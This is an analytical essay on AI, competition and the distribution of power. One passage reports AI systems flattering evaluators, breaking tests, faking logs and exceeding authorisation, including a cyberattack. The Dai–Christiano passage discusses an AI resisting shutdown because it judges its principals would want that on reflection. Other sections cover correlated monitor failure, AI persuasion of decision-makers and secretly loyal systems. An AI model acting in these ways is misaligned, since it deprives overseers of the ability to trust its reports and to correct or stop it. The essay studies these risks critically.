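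The effects on price look small next to the gains from patience or threats in the models above, but they can be a large part of what the two sides are bargaining over. If a lamp is worth $15 to its seller and $25 to its buyer, changing the price by $2.50 moves a quarter of the $10 gain from one to the other. Small losses also add up. Someone who put all their wealth into every trade and lost 2% each time would have about 1% of it left after 228 trades. Few people trade like that, and those who noticed their losses could switch to a better agent.

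### What a compromise needs

Bargaining can also help a weak agent get more of what it wants without making a strong one worse off. Tomasik gives the example of one group that mainly wants planets for their metal and another that mainly wants stars for their energy. Suppose there are 100 of each, and the minority owns one planet and one star. It values planets three times as much as stars, and the majority has the opposite preference. If the minority swaps its star for two of the majority's planets, the value of its holdings rises from 4 to 9. The majority gains too, from 396 to 397.

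Compromise works here because the two groups want different things. If their values were directly opposed, every gain for one would be a loss for the other. Compromise is also more attractive to agents with diminishing returns, who value each additional gain less than the last. For example, someone who wants only one immortal copy of themselves would much prefer a tiny guaranteed share to a small chance of owning everything.

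Some agents would rather gamble on getting everything than accept a share. If an agent values a single huge mind in proportion to the square of its size, a mind made from half of all matter is worth only a quarter as much to it as a mind made from all of it. A 50% chance of getting everything is then worth twice as much as a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. People with sacred values can also be difficult to bargain with, because offering them money may make them less willing to compromise, though they may accept a concession on something else they hold sacred.

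Even when a deal would help both sides, they have to agree on how strong each side is. In 2008, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that charities for and against gun control should cancel out part of their spending and give the money to a cause they both support. Tomasik offers several reasons this hasn't caught on, including that each side may overestimate how much its own campaigning achieves. Another is that the less effective side would have to admit it is worse at campaigning, since it should cancel $2 for every $1 from opponents who get twice as much done per dollar.

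## Who steers when AI systems do the optimising

An agent doesn't need much ability of its own if it can direct something capable. Carlsmith separates three things that people often confuse: labour, the values that direct it, and what those values are about. If parents hire a security guard to protect their sleeping children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value.

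The guard may be much stronger than the parents and still have no say in whom to protect. Carlsmith thinks people will eventually be uncompetitive at almost every kind of work, but under his distinction they could still steer. Each person might have an AI system that earns money, negotiates and defends them, then hands over the proceeds to use as they like. Carlsmith finds this picture strange and problematic in many ways, but thinks its core is worth examining.

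In the 1% case, the other 99% could then make up for their lack of skill by using AI systems as good as the able agent's. For people in general to keep steering this way, at least three conditions have to hold:

- The AI systems pursue the aims of their *principals*, the people or groups they act for.
- The principals can still redirect the systems when they change their minds or notice a mistake.
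- Access to capable systems is not so unequal that a few principals can overrule everyone else.

If the first condition fails, the AI systems' own goals may determine what the labour is used for. If only the third fails, people still steer, but very few of them.

### The cost of getting AI to pursue the right aims

The *alignment tax* is whatever someone gives up in speed, money or performance to get an AI system that pursues the intended aims. One reason for the tax may be that some aims are harder to measure than others. A company can count clicks on a website, but it can't easily measure how much good the website does. Carlsmith distinguishes this tax from the disadvantages, covered in the next section, that some values would have even without it.

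It matters a great deal whether the alignment tax is a one-time loss of resources or a lasting reduction in growth. Suppose people hold 99 units of resources and an unaligned AI holds 1, and both would otherwise double their resources every year. If people lose half of their resources once, they keep 98% of the total. If alignment instead slows their growth from 100% a year to 80%, the AI catches up after about 44 years, or after 16 if it slows their growth to 50%.

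Even a one-off delay can decide a race. Suppose either of two companies could be ahead by up to four months, with every lead equally likely, and whoever finishes first takes everything. A company that spends an extra month on alignment cuts its chance of winning from 50% to 37.5%, and one that spends three extra months cuts it to 12.5%.

Companies also have to check whether they got what they paid for. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) imagines AI systems running factories, writing most code and handling complicated lawsuits. As people understand less of this work, they have more reason to train the systems on results alone. A system might then get good ratings by flattering its evaluators, writing code that breaks their tests, or producing false logs that hide its errors.

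If people catch an AI system misbehaving and penalise it in training, it might learn to behave well, or it might learn to misbehave only when nobody is likely to notice. Christiano didn't know which of these would happen, but he expected that if the problem was real, clear experimental evidence would probably appear before a catastrophe.

In 2026, AI systems exceeded what their developers had authorised. OpenAI's agents, for example, carried out the cyberattack that METR investigated, and others probed government sites before the company paused training. So even a leading developer can't take the first condition for granted with its own systems.

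These incidents are weaker evidence about the agents' ultimate goals, because an agent too eager to finish its assigned task could break the same rules as one with long-term goals of its own. We also can't tell from a list of incidents how often agents overstep, because it leaves out the times they stayed within their limits. OpenAI could still stop the training, so in that case people had kept some authority over the systems.

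### Deferring to people who cannot follow the plan

A principal who can correct an AI system has some protection if the system's aims are wrong. Wei Dai objected in the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption* that this protection may make the system uncompetitive. People make many mistakes compared with an ideal strategist, and an AI that respects their wishes will respect those mistakes too. For example, if people fail to understand a subtle plan that an unaligned AI is using, an AI that waits for their approval may be unable to copy it.

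We can use the crude formula from the first section to estimate roughly how much control people lose this way. Suppose an unaligned AI has 1% of the resources and an ability of 10. People have the other 99%, and their AI could also reach 10, but they approve only the plans they understand, which limits its ability to 3. The unaligned AI then gets 10/(10 + 297), or about 3.3% of the control. It would get 1% if people let their own AI act without approval, and about 9% if they had an ability of only 1. A rich majority can therefore be fairly cautious without losing much control, unless the difference in ability compounds.

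Christiano replied that he had broader instructions in mind than Dai supposed. A user would tell the AI to make money and keep them in control of the company, or to gain flexible influence for them to use later. They wouldn't have to work out for themselves that car companies are profitable and tell the AI to start one.

Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier writings described much narrower requests, such as scheduling an appointment without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected the argument relied on narrow preferences to show the AI was safe and on broad ones to show it was competitive. Christiano answered that the narrow versions were methods for one step of training, and that the AI that people finally used would learn from an even more capable AI.

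He also clarified that he meant *preferences on reflection*, roughly what a person would want after thinking the matter through under good conditions. People often can't tell whether they are in control of a complicated situation, so an AI that keeps them in control can't rely only on their current impression. Dai took this to mean that the AI should choose actions it could justify to a hypothetical person, who might have other AI systems to help check the reasoning. That person could approve a plan without fully understanding it, much as a company's directors can rely on an engineer's report.

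This makes the AI more competitive, but it changes what the principal's authority consists of. Dai gave the example of someone pressing a shutdown button when the AI believes that, on reflection, they would want it to keep running. If the AI follows their reflective preferences, it may resist being turned off. Christiano replied that the wish to be able to correct the AI is one of those preferences. He thinks a well-calibrated AI with a good understanding of people should usually be right if it ever decides not to defer.

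Christiano's answer is reasonable if the AI already has the right aims. But people want a shutdown button mainly in case it has the wrong ones, and then it might also be wrong about what they would want on reflection. A button that works whatever the AI believes is therefore safer, even if people sometimes press it by mistake.

People need to know when to intervene. Christiano expects AI systems to eventually do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, because people will be too slow. If three independent monitors each miss 10% of serious problems, all three will miss only 0.1%. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, together they could still miss 10%. Even in the futures he considers good, Christiano thinks AI systems acting together could take power from people, so it matters a great deal that they don't all fail at once.

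### Persuading the principal instead of defeating the AI

An AI that faithfully follows its principal can still serve a rival who changes the principal's mind. The principal may be an easier target than the AI, which the rival would otherwise have to break into or outperform. Deference makes this worse, because an obedient AI will carry out even the instructions that somebody talked its principal into.

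Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. They were not told which they were talking to. Half of the conversations lasted 14 minutes or less. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral subject.

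| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | Extra points for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have written in their place. Their effect rose by 1.0 points, which was not statistically significant, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

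The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its average message had 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants were poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both were about equally persuasive.

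In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group. Talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

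A temporary change of mind can have lasting effects if it leads to a decision that is hard to reverse. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of people. Suppose a board votes 6–3 against giving an AI system permanent control of a company's investments, and each opponent then talks separately with a persuader and switches at these rates. An AI would win the two votes it needs about 87% of the time, compared with 44% to 66% for a human.

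Real board members would probably be harder to persuade. The participants were paid volunteers with little at stake, and the persuaders were strangers who communicated only by text. Board members could also wait before deciding, ask a trusted colleague, or have their own AI check the claims. A delay between the conversation and the vote seems especially useful because the effect of persuasion fades.

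Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, the companies that supply it could keep an advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities and campaigners compete with richer opponents.

### Rulers who no longer need other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and tax collectors, any of whom might refuse an order. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this dependence has limited governments. A ruler who badly mistreats the security forces, or the population they come from, risks a coup or an uprising that nobody will put down. AI systems that could do these jobs would remove much of that risk.

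Suppose a president needs ten commanders to carry out an illegal order, and each has an independent 80% chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is about 11%. If AI systems that always obey replace eight of them, the chance rises to 64%. Real commanders would also watch one another, so one refusal might lead to more. Replacing most of them with AI systems would remove that effect too.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made this argument in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. They worry about AI systems that are loyal to an institution's leader instead of its rules, systems with secret loyalties to whoever built them, and small groups with exclusive access to the best models. In each case, the AI could be perfectly aligned with somebody. The first two conditions would hold only for the people staging the coup.

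A group's exclusive access to the most capable AI might not last long if open-weight models stay only four to seven months behind. But a few months might be long enough for a coup, especially if the group also has an unreleased model or much more computing power than anyone else.

Some remedies limit the principals' authority. If military AI systems refuse unlawful orders, they restore part of the check that human soldiers provide. But they have to judge which orders are unlawful, and a leader may be unable to overrule them when they get it wrong. Requiring several people from different institutions to approve important orders relies less on the AI's judgement, but it works only if no single leader can replace or persuade them all.

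### How people could lose influence without a seizure of power

Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require a coup or AI systems that seek power. They think economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. The first is that people influence them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that these institutions need human work and thought to function, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably cooperative. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on human work and thought.

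For over a century, about 60% of national income in the United States has gone to workers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI systems replaced most workers, people would lose their main source of income and with it much of their influence over what companies produce. Competition would also push companies to let AI systems make more decisions, because a firm that waited for human approval would be slower than its rivals.

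Governments might come to depend less on their citizens, as some oil-rich states already do. Suppose a government collects 100 units of tax, of which 80 come from people's work and spending. If a quarter of the people refuse to pay, it loses 20 units. If AI companies instead pay 95 units and people pay only 5, the same refusal costs it 1.25 units.

Something similar could happen to culture. Ideologies that ruined their followers have tended to disappear, because those followers' communities lost out to others. If AI systems can create ideas and pass them on to one another, an ideology could keep spreading even while harming the people exposed to it.

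Kulveit and colleagues think many remedies would shift the problem from one institution to another. For example, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on the government for their living while the government depended less and less on them.

They distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off, perhaps better off than today, but their share of influence shrinks. In *absolute disempowerment*, they can no longer meet their basic needs, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment could continue for a long time without looking like a crisis.

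### Whether everyone would lose control, or only most people

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply by Davidson, accepts that wages may disappear but argues that some people would keep economic power, because by default people would still own the machines. AI systems need not have any income. If they did earn wages, developers could make so many copies that competition would push wages down towards running costs, and governments could tax the rest. Income from capital could concentrate heavily, for the reasons given earlier, and that would leave a small group of people in charge.

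Davidson makes a similar point about governments. A few dozen people lead the most important states and AI companies. If they had solved alignment, they could ask honest and very capable AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and it is hard to see why they would all carry on if the answer were yes. He guesses that everyone losing control despite technical alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

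This seems to be the strongest reply to the claim that *everyone* would lose control, though, as Davidson recognises, it is less reassuring for the other 99% of people. It may also overstate the importance of formal authority. The British government does many things in the King's name that the King doesn't decide, and a chief executive who approves whatever an AI system recommends could be in a similar position.

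Good advice may not be enough if leaders are stuck in a conflict with each other. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors imagined several small states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. Better diplomats might find a settlement, but they might also race to make binding threats first, and the less capable ones might refuse a complicated deal for fear of a trap. The co-author was unsure whether such problems become easier or harder to solve when everyone gets smarter together.

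The disagreement is also about what counts as losing control. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Carlsmith distinguishes who does the labour of deciding from whose values direct it, and this fraction measures the first but may reveal little about the second. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that giving decisions to well-aligned AI could increase people's effective control, because people are often selfish or incompetent. A better measure would also record how often people overrule an AI decision and whether the change takes effect. This would still be imperfect, since people have no reason to overrule a system that serves them well.

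Davidson also describes a version of the scenario that he finds more convincing than he expected. In it, AI systems are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power, and many companies compete to sell them. Customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks. People who insist on honest AI use it less and gradually lose economic ground. He doubts this would last, because people could set millions of AI systems to work on improving alignment, though those systems might be too misaligned to make much progress.

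A slow loss of influence would give people time to react. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios include feedback that worsens the problem but omit feedback that would slow it. People form movements, governments change course, and the mere expectation of powerful AI might cause serious conflict before the technology arrives. His historical comparisons show that societies often resist or redirect new technologies, but he doesn't claim that AI will follow any particular precedent.

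Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would make it harder for people to organise. The timing of resistance probably matters most. Workers who strike while their employer still needs them can win concessions, including legal rights that outlast their bargaining power. If they wait until AI systems can do their jobs, they will have to rely on votes, property and existing rights.

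## How competition selects among values, and what could stop it

Even if everyone had equally able AI systems that followed their instructions exactly, some people's values would still put them at an economic disadvantage. Suppose two groups each start with half of the world's resources. One refuses to do certain profitable things, so the ratio of the other group's resources to its own grows by 1% a year. After 100 years the scrupulous group holds 27% of the total, and after 500 years it holds 0.7%. Under the strategy-stealing assumption, it could have matched its rival's strategy, but it chose not to because of its values.

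Carlsmith distinguishes two problems that people often confuse. In *negative-sum competition*, everyone ends up worse off than they could have been, so everyone would agree to stop if they could trust one another. In the other, some agents' values give them a lasting advantage, and they don't want to stop competing. Agreements can solve negative-sum competition but are much less useful against agents who like things as they are.

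### Races that everyone would rather end

Carlsmith illustrates negative-sum competition with a wasteful race to settle space, an example he takes from Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). Suppose two groups of settlers can reach 100 galaxies between them. If both expand slowly, each gets 50 galaxies and can use them all. If both race, each still gets 50 but burns 20 of them to gain speed, which leaves 30. If only one races, it gets 90, burns 36 and has 54 left, while the slow group gets 10. Each group does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer 50 galaxies to 30, so they would sign an agreement to go slowly if each could check that the other was keeping it.

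In Hanson's model of space colonization, competition also changes the mix of settlers. Settlers send out "seeds" that travel between "oases" such as stars, and whoever arrives first keeps the oasis. If settlers' values vary and no one controls the colonies, the frontier is eventually occupied by those who travel at the highest speed they can sustain. At that speed, on average, only one of the seeds launched from a frontier oasis survives to start a new colony. If more survived, some settlers could travel a little faster, accept heavier losses and still pull ahead.

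Tough seeds are therefore extremely valuable. Suppose the risk of destruction is the same for every light-year, and one ordinary seed in a trillion survives the journey. Halving the risk per light-year raises the survival rate to one in a million, and halving it again raises it to about one in a thousand. Sending a thousand of the toughest seeds would then produce about as many survivors, on average, as sending a trillion ordinary ones.

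Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Settlers who fall behind but keep their ancestors' values hurry to catch up instead of staying to build a lasting civilisation. A race among people who would all rather slow down can therefore end with the frontier controlled by agents who don't want to slow down, so there may be a limited time in which an agreement to slow down would work. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) makes the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during "a crucial era".

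Hanson notes that a slower, later wave of settlers with different values could use whatever the first wave found too slow to be worth exploiting. If it set out from the same place at about the same time and moved at 79% of the first wave's speed, it would cover about half as much space. He did not model these later waves in detail, and he regarded this as perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis.

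### Agents with no reason to agree

*Power-maximising values* treat growth and resource capture as ends in themselves. Carlsmith calls agents with these values "locusts", though he now regrets the word because it makes them sound like pests. An agent that wants to turn galaxies into paperclips has a reason to save galaxies, so it would join an agreement to stop burning them. A power-maximiser that wants to expand as fast as possible might accept a border if fighting would slow it down, but it would not agree to stop burning galaxies or to grow more slowly. If it also values weapons for their own sake, it would refuse to limit those too.

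The power-maximiser gains an advantage only from moves that other agents consider too wasteful. Almost anyone with long-term goals would burn one galaxy to capture two more, but only the power-maximiser would burn one to gain just half a galaxy on average.

Even a small gain in speed could matter a great deal. Suppose a power-maximiser and another group start 10 light-years apart at the same time, and whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. If the other group travels more slowly by a fraction p, then the power-maximiser eventually surrounds it. The farthest the slower group can get, moving directly away from its rival, is

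10 × (1 − p) ÷ p light-years

If it is 1% slower, it gets 990 light-years, which is almost nothing on the scale of the universe. If it is slower by one part in a trillion, it could in theory get 10 trillion light-years. In practice, the expansion of the universe puts galaxies out of reach at far shorter distances, so the two groups would get nearly equal shares.

No one knows how much speed an advanced civilisation could gain by burning resources that others would save. Carlsmith also admits that the example is slightly unfair, because he was free to pick whichever rival values would do best. A real contest might never include a pure power-maximiser, but one could arise without anyone designing it. People and companies often come to value money or growth for its own sake after pursuing it for other reasons, and if those who do grow faster, competition will gradually favour them more.

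### Other values that cost something

Carlsmith lists several less exotic handicaps. An agent that refuses to lie, steal or break promises has fewer options than one that will do anything. The most competitive strategy might also involve suffering or exploitation, and an agent that cares about the victims would count that harm as a loss even if the strategy succeeded. Another agent might use the same strategy without thinking about the harm, even though it would be horrified if it did. Its thoughtlessness is partly a failure of reasoning, but would still be a competitive advantage.

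If a group cares about fragile beings, its rivals can threaten them, and looking after them can take a lot of resources even if nobody makes a threat. A group that has to keep biological people alive needs food, air and protection from disease, while a group of AI systems may need only power and spare parts.

These handicaps depend on who the competitors are. If both sides refuse to lie, honesty puts neither at a disadvantage. Some moral constraints may even be useful, because others will make deals with an agent that keeps its promises. That benefit would shrink if technology allowed dishonest agents to make binding promises too.

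Preventing *value drift*, the gradual change of values between an agent and its successors, also slows an agent's growth. Suppose a careful agent and a careless agent start with equal resources. The careful agent checks that every new generation of AI systems shares its values, so its resources double every 11 months. The careless agent skips the checks, and its resources double every 10 months. After about 92 years, the careless agent's successors have 1,024 times as many resources as the careful agent's.

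The careless agent might do better than the careful one even if it cares only about how many resources serve its own values. If 5% of its successors abandon those values in each generation, only 0.35% of its line still holds them after 110 generations, and nearly all of its resources serve values it never had. But its line is 1,024 times as large as the careful agent's, so the 0.35% is still 3.6 times what the careful agent has. In this example, skipping the checks leaves more resources serving the agent's values as long as less than about 6% of its successors abandon them in each generation.

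This example assumes unlimited room to grow. Once resources run short, successors whose values have drifted become rivals, so it is more worthwhile to be careful. Competition may therefore favour carelessness most strongly on new frontiers, where there is a lot to claim and little time to check anyone.

### Competing now and spending later

Many people who think about the far future expect values and competition to *decouple*, meaning that an agent's values would stop affecting how well it competes. A patient agent can do whatever its most ruthless rival does, then use what it gains for different ends once the contest is over. Assadi says the earliest version of this argument he knows of is Carl Shulman's, and that Christiano developed it further.

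The argument is strongest for space settlement. A self-copying spacecraft must already carry a huge amount of information about how to navigate, mine and build. Instructions to create happy lives after the last reachable galaxy has been claimed would add very little to its weight. Settlers also have a natural time to start using their resources for what they value, because once the last galaxies are claimed, there are no more galaxies to compete for.

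This works only if the agent is willing to wait, possibly for billions of years, and the contest ends. If owners always have to use everything they have to defend their galaxies, they never get to do what they were waiting for. The agent must also be willing to use the most competitive methods in the meantime, so waiting doesn't help an agent that objects to those methods.

The most serious objection to this plan is that the agent's successors may not keep its values. They would have to act like power-maximisers for a very long time and then stop. Successors who wanted to keep expanding would be at no disadvantage before the stopping date, and after it they would continue to grow while the others did not.

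Digital agents might solve this problem much better than people have, because they can keep many copies of their instructions, compare them and correct errors. But copying a goal exactly is easier than designing a more capable system that will interpret it in the same way. An agent that has to redesign itself many times to stay competitive therefore faces a harder problem than a spacecraft carrying a fixed set of instructions. Decoupling seems plausible if most of the redesigning happens before the race begins, but much less plausible if competition keeps favoring new kinds of mind throughout.

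### Futures that nobody chooses

Assadi calls a future *evolutionary* if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future can still include elections and markets, as long as nobody set up the overall competition for a purpose. A compromise that leaves everyone a little disappointed doesn't count, because the parties chose it.

His main historical example is the spread of farming. A very small difference in growth would have been enough for farmers to replace foragers, even if farmers were no better at planning. Suppose farmers were 1% of the population and their numbers grew 0.1% a year faster than the foragers'. Nobody would notice this difference, which is one extra person a year in a community of 1,000, but farmers would make up half of the population after about 4,600 years and 99% after about 9,200.

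Assadi presents his account as a plausible interpretation of the evidence, which includes a genetic study suggesting that farming spread through Europe partly because farmers migrated. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he acknowledges that no early farmers left memoirs saying they didn't want to farm. If many foragers took up farming because they liked it, the example would be weaker, but it would still show that a way of life can spread across most of the world without anyone deciding that it should.

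Assadi's definition depends on what people would have chosen beforehand. Agents who come out of a competitive process will probably approve of the result, since workers who enjoy their work tend to do it better. Digital minds might evolve to love working all the time and then sincerely report that things had turned out well. Assadi also mentions a more extreme possibility from Bostrom, that minds lose consciousness altogether because it doesn't help them compete.

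Modern life may make this kind of selection look weaker than it will be in the long run. Many countries restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels. Assadi thinks this makes those countries less competitive, yet they haven't disappeared. One explanation is that people are far richer than they need to be to survive. Another is that technology changes before competition can settle which institutions suit it best.

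Hanson calls the present period a "dreamtime", in which people can keep beliefs and habits that don't help them survive. According to Hear This Idea's interview, the dreamtime might end because fixed laws of nature limit how much better any task can be done, so technological progress would slow while populations could keep growing. Digital minds could make this happen very fast. If each one earned 100 times its running costs, total earnings stayed fixed and the number of copies doubled every month, they would fall to subsistence in less than seven months. This assumes that someone keeps making copies after doing so stops being profitable for the existing ones.

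### Three possible barriers

Assadi argues that it is hard to see how people could avoid an evolutionary future without a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders.

A world government could ban practices that help whoever adopts them but harm everyone in the long run. It might form voluntarily, as national elites merge and international bodies gain the power to enforce their decisions, or it might come from conquest. Assadi points out that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world's economic output to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to 95%. The 95% figure seems too high. Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to everyone else's, and the same relative growth would take a country from 15% to about 76%. Reaching 95% would require relative growth of about 108-fold.

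The government would also have to last, because its collapse would let the competition start again. If it had a 0.1% chance of collapsing in each century, it would have about a 90% chance of surviving for 10,000 years but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving for a million.

Strong multilateral coordination could also stop competition from selecting among values, without a single ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots and moved along by one each day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. The fishers enforced these rules themselves. Coordinating the whole world is much harder, partly because the parties have to check that others are complying.

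A programming contest in 2015 showed how hard verification can be. Entrants had to write a program that appeared to verify nuclear warheads honestly but would also accept fakes. The winning program changed how much of the data it compared, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. Countries that build an inspection system together would therefore need to worry about hidden tricks in it. An agreement among everyone else would also have to restrain power-maximisers by force, since they wouldn't join.

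Groups with a strong enough defensive advantage could ignore their competitors, so they would not need a ruler or an agreement. Assadi gives the example of hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands. The sea protected their way of life for a long time, but farmers could reach them once ships improved.

These barriers give a simple lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

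Assadi doesn't recommend any particular numbers, and the ones in this table are purely illustrative.

| Chance that each barrier is absent, given that the earlier ones are absent | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7% |
| 0.6 | 21.6% |
| 0.9 | 72.9% |

If there is also a 20% chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first, the bound of about 22% falls to about 17%.

The true probability could be higher than the bound, because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. But the bound depends on the assumption that an evolutionary future is certain if all three barriers are absent. Competition might instead stop selecting among values, or the most competitive way of life might be one that people would have chosen anyway. Someone who thinks there is a one in four chance of escaping in one of these ways would lower the bound from 22% to about 16%.

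### When the shares freeze

*Lock-in* is a state in which who holds control, or which values prevail, can no longer change. AI systems could bring it about by enforcing a fixed set of rules. They don't age, they can correct errors in their copies, and people could reset them to an earlier version if their goals drifted. Assadi thinks this might let a civilisation keep its values indefinitely, and would count this as humanity choosing its future if some group of humans had picked the goals, though that group could be very small.

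If settlers can defend whatever they reach first, the division of space becomes permanent once they have claimed it all, even without common rules. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will also carry groups of galaxies too far apart to affect one another.

The date of the freeze determines how long any advantage can compound. The table shows the share of resources held by an agent that starts with 1% and grows faster than everyone else, whether because of its ability or its values.

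| Shares freeze after | Agent grows 2% a year faster | Agent grows 5% a year faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 1% | 1% |
| 50 years | 2.6% | 10% |
| 100 years | 6.8% | 57% |
| 200 years | 35% | 99.4% |
| 300 years | 79% | Almost 100% |

A 2% advantage hardly matters if shares freeze within 50 years, but it gives an agent most of the world if the freeze comes after 300. An early freeze therefore protects people whose values slow them down, but it also makes the inequalities of that moment permanent. Announcing the date in advance could make things worse, since everyone would have a reason to grab as much as possible beforehand.

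Nobody knows whether settlements in space would be easy to defend. An essay in Nautilus draws on evolutionary biology and international relations to argue that spreading through space could make humanity's annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* replies to a similar argument by Phil Torres and calls his picture of conflict "largely flawed and unpersuasive". If attackers have the advantage, a settlement's share could keep changing long after it claims its territory.

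### The case against freezing

Stopping competition could lead to something much worse than its advocates usually imagine. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state could be unusually stable. Its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with, and its leaders could let the economy stagnate without falling behind a rival. The leaders might even prefer stagnation, because avoiding all change is easier than working out which changes threaten them.

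A freeze could also preserve mistakes. If people in 1700 had locked in their laws and morals, slavery might still be legal. Even a well-meaning world government might get worse over time, since without competitors nothing would force it to fix its failures. Assadi also suspects that efforts to prevent an evolutionary future may achieve little. If competition shapes history more than decisions do, that is a reason to doubt that today's decisions can accomplish much.

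A future won by power-maximisers may be less bleak than the word "locusts" suggests. Carlsmith points out that successful power-maximisers would probably have to be extremely intelligent, because they would need to build spacecraft, solve new problems and deal with clever rivals. If any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, their world would contain a great deal of consciousness. They might also keep learning, and competition could produce a changing variety of ways of life instead of endless copies of one thing. It could also produce valuable things as by-products, as evolution produced love, music and friendship in humans.

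But the same process also produced parasites and famine. Agents benefit from cooperating mainly with those who can help or hurt them, so cooperation may do little to protect the weak, as people's treatment of farm animals suggests. A trait only loosely connected with power could also disappear if agents got much better at finding efficient substitutes for it. Carlsmith thinks people shouldn't simply let competition run unrestrained, because the results could plausibly be terrible. He expects that in the best futures at least the power-maximisers will be restrained, despite the dangers of giving anyone the authority to restrain them.

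A narrow ban on creating power-maximising agents would be much less dangerous than freezing everything, because other values could keep changing and competing. It would still be hard to enforce, because inspectors would have to tell an agent that wants growth for its own sake from one that is saving up for something else, and the two may behave identically until the second starts to spend.

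## What changes when power is spread more widely

Any authority strong enough to restrain power-maximisers could abuse its position, so many people would rather spread power than trust a single enforcer. The effect depends on what they spread. Giving people more resources doesn't improve their skill at using them, so a skilled agent can dominate a group even when everyone owns the same amount.

Suppose 1,000 agents have equal resources. One has an ability of 1,000 and the others each have an ability of 1. Under the crude formula from the first section, the most able agent has 1,000 of the 1,999 units of influence, or about half, although it owns only 0.1% of the resources.

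We can measure this concentration by squaring each agent's share of influence, adding up the squares and dividing 1 by the total. The result is the *effective number of holders*. If all 1,000 agents had equal influence, it would be 1,000. Here it is

1 ÷ [(1,000/1,999)² + 999 × (1/1,999)²] ≈ 4

| Change | Able agent's share of influence | Effective number of holders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 4 |
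| Half of the able agent's resources go to the others | 33% | 9 |
| Everyone else's ability rises from 1 to 10 | 9% | 110 |
| Everyone else's ability rises from 1 to 100 | 1% | 926 |

Redistributing resources has little effect here because the able agent has few to redistribute. Raising the other agents' ability has a much larger effect, provided they control the source of that ability. If all 999 rented their AI systems from one supplier that could secretly steer those systems, the supplier would have 99% of the influence in the last row, and the effective number would be about 1.

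The effective number also does not measure who can overrule whom. In the first row, the able agent narrowly outweighs the other 999 combined. Four agents with equal influence would also have an effective number of 4, but any three of them could outvote the fourth.

### Why many holders might be safer

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in his essay "Balance of Power" that governments should mandate diffusion, the spread of technology and know-how beyond the organisations that developed them. Common technical standards do this by letting rivals' products work together, and bans on non-compete agreements do it by letting employees take what they have learned to another company.

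Requiring the leader in AI to share its research sooner spreads ability more widely. If AI capability doubles every four months, a rule that cut the followers' lag from four months to two would reduce the leader's advantage from a factor of 2 to about 1.4. The rule would also give the leader less reason to pay for research, because it would soon have to share the results.

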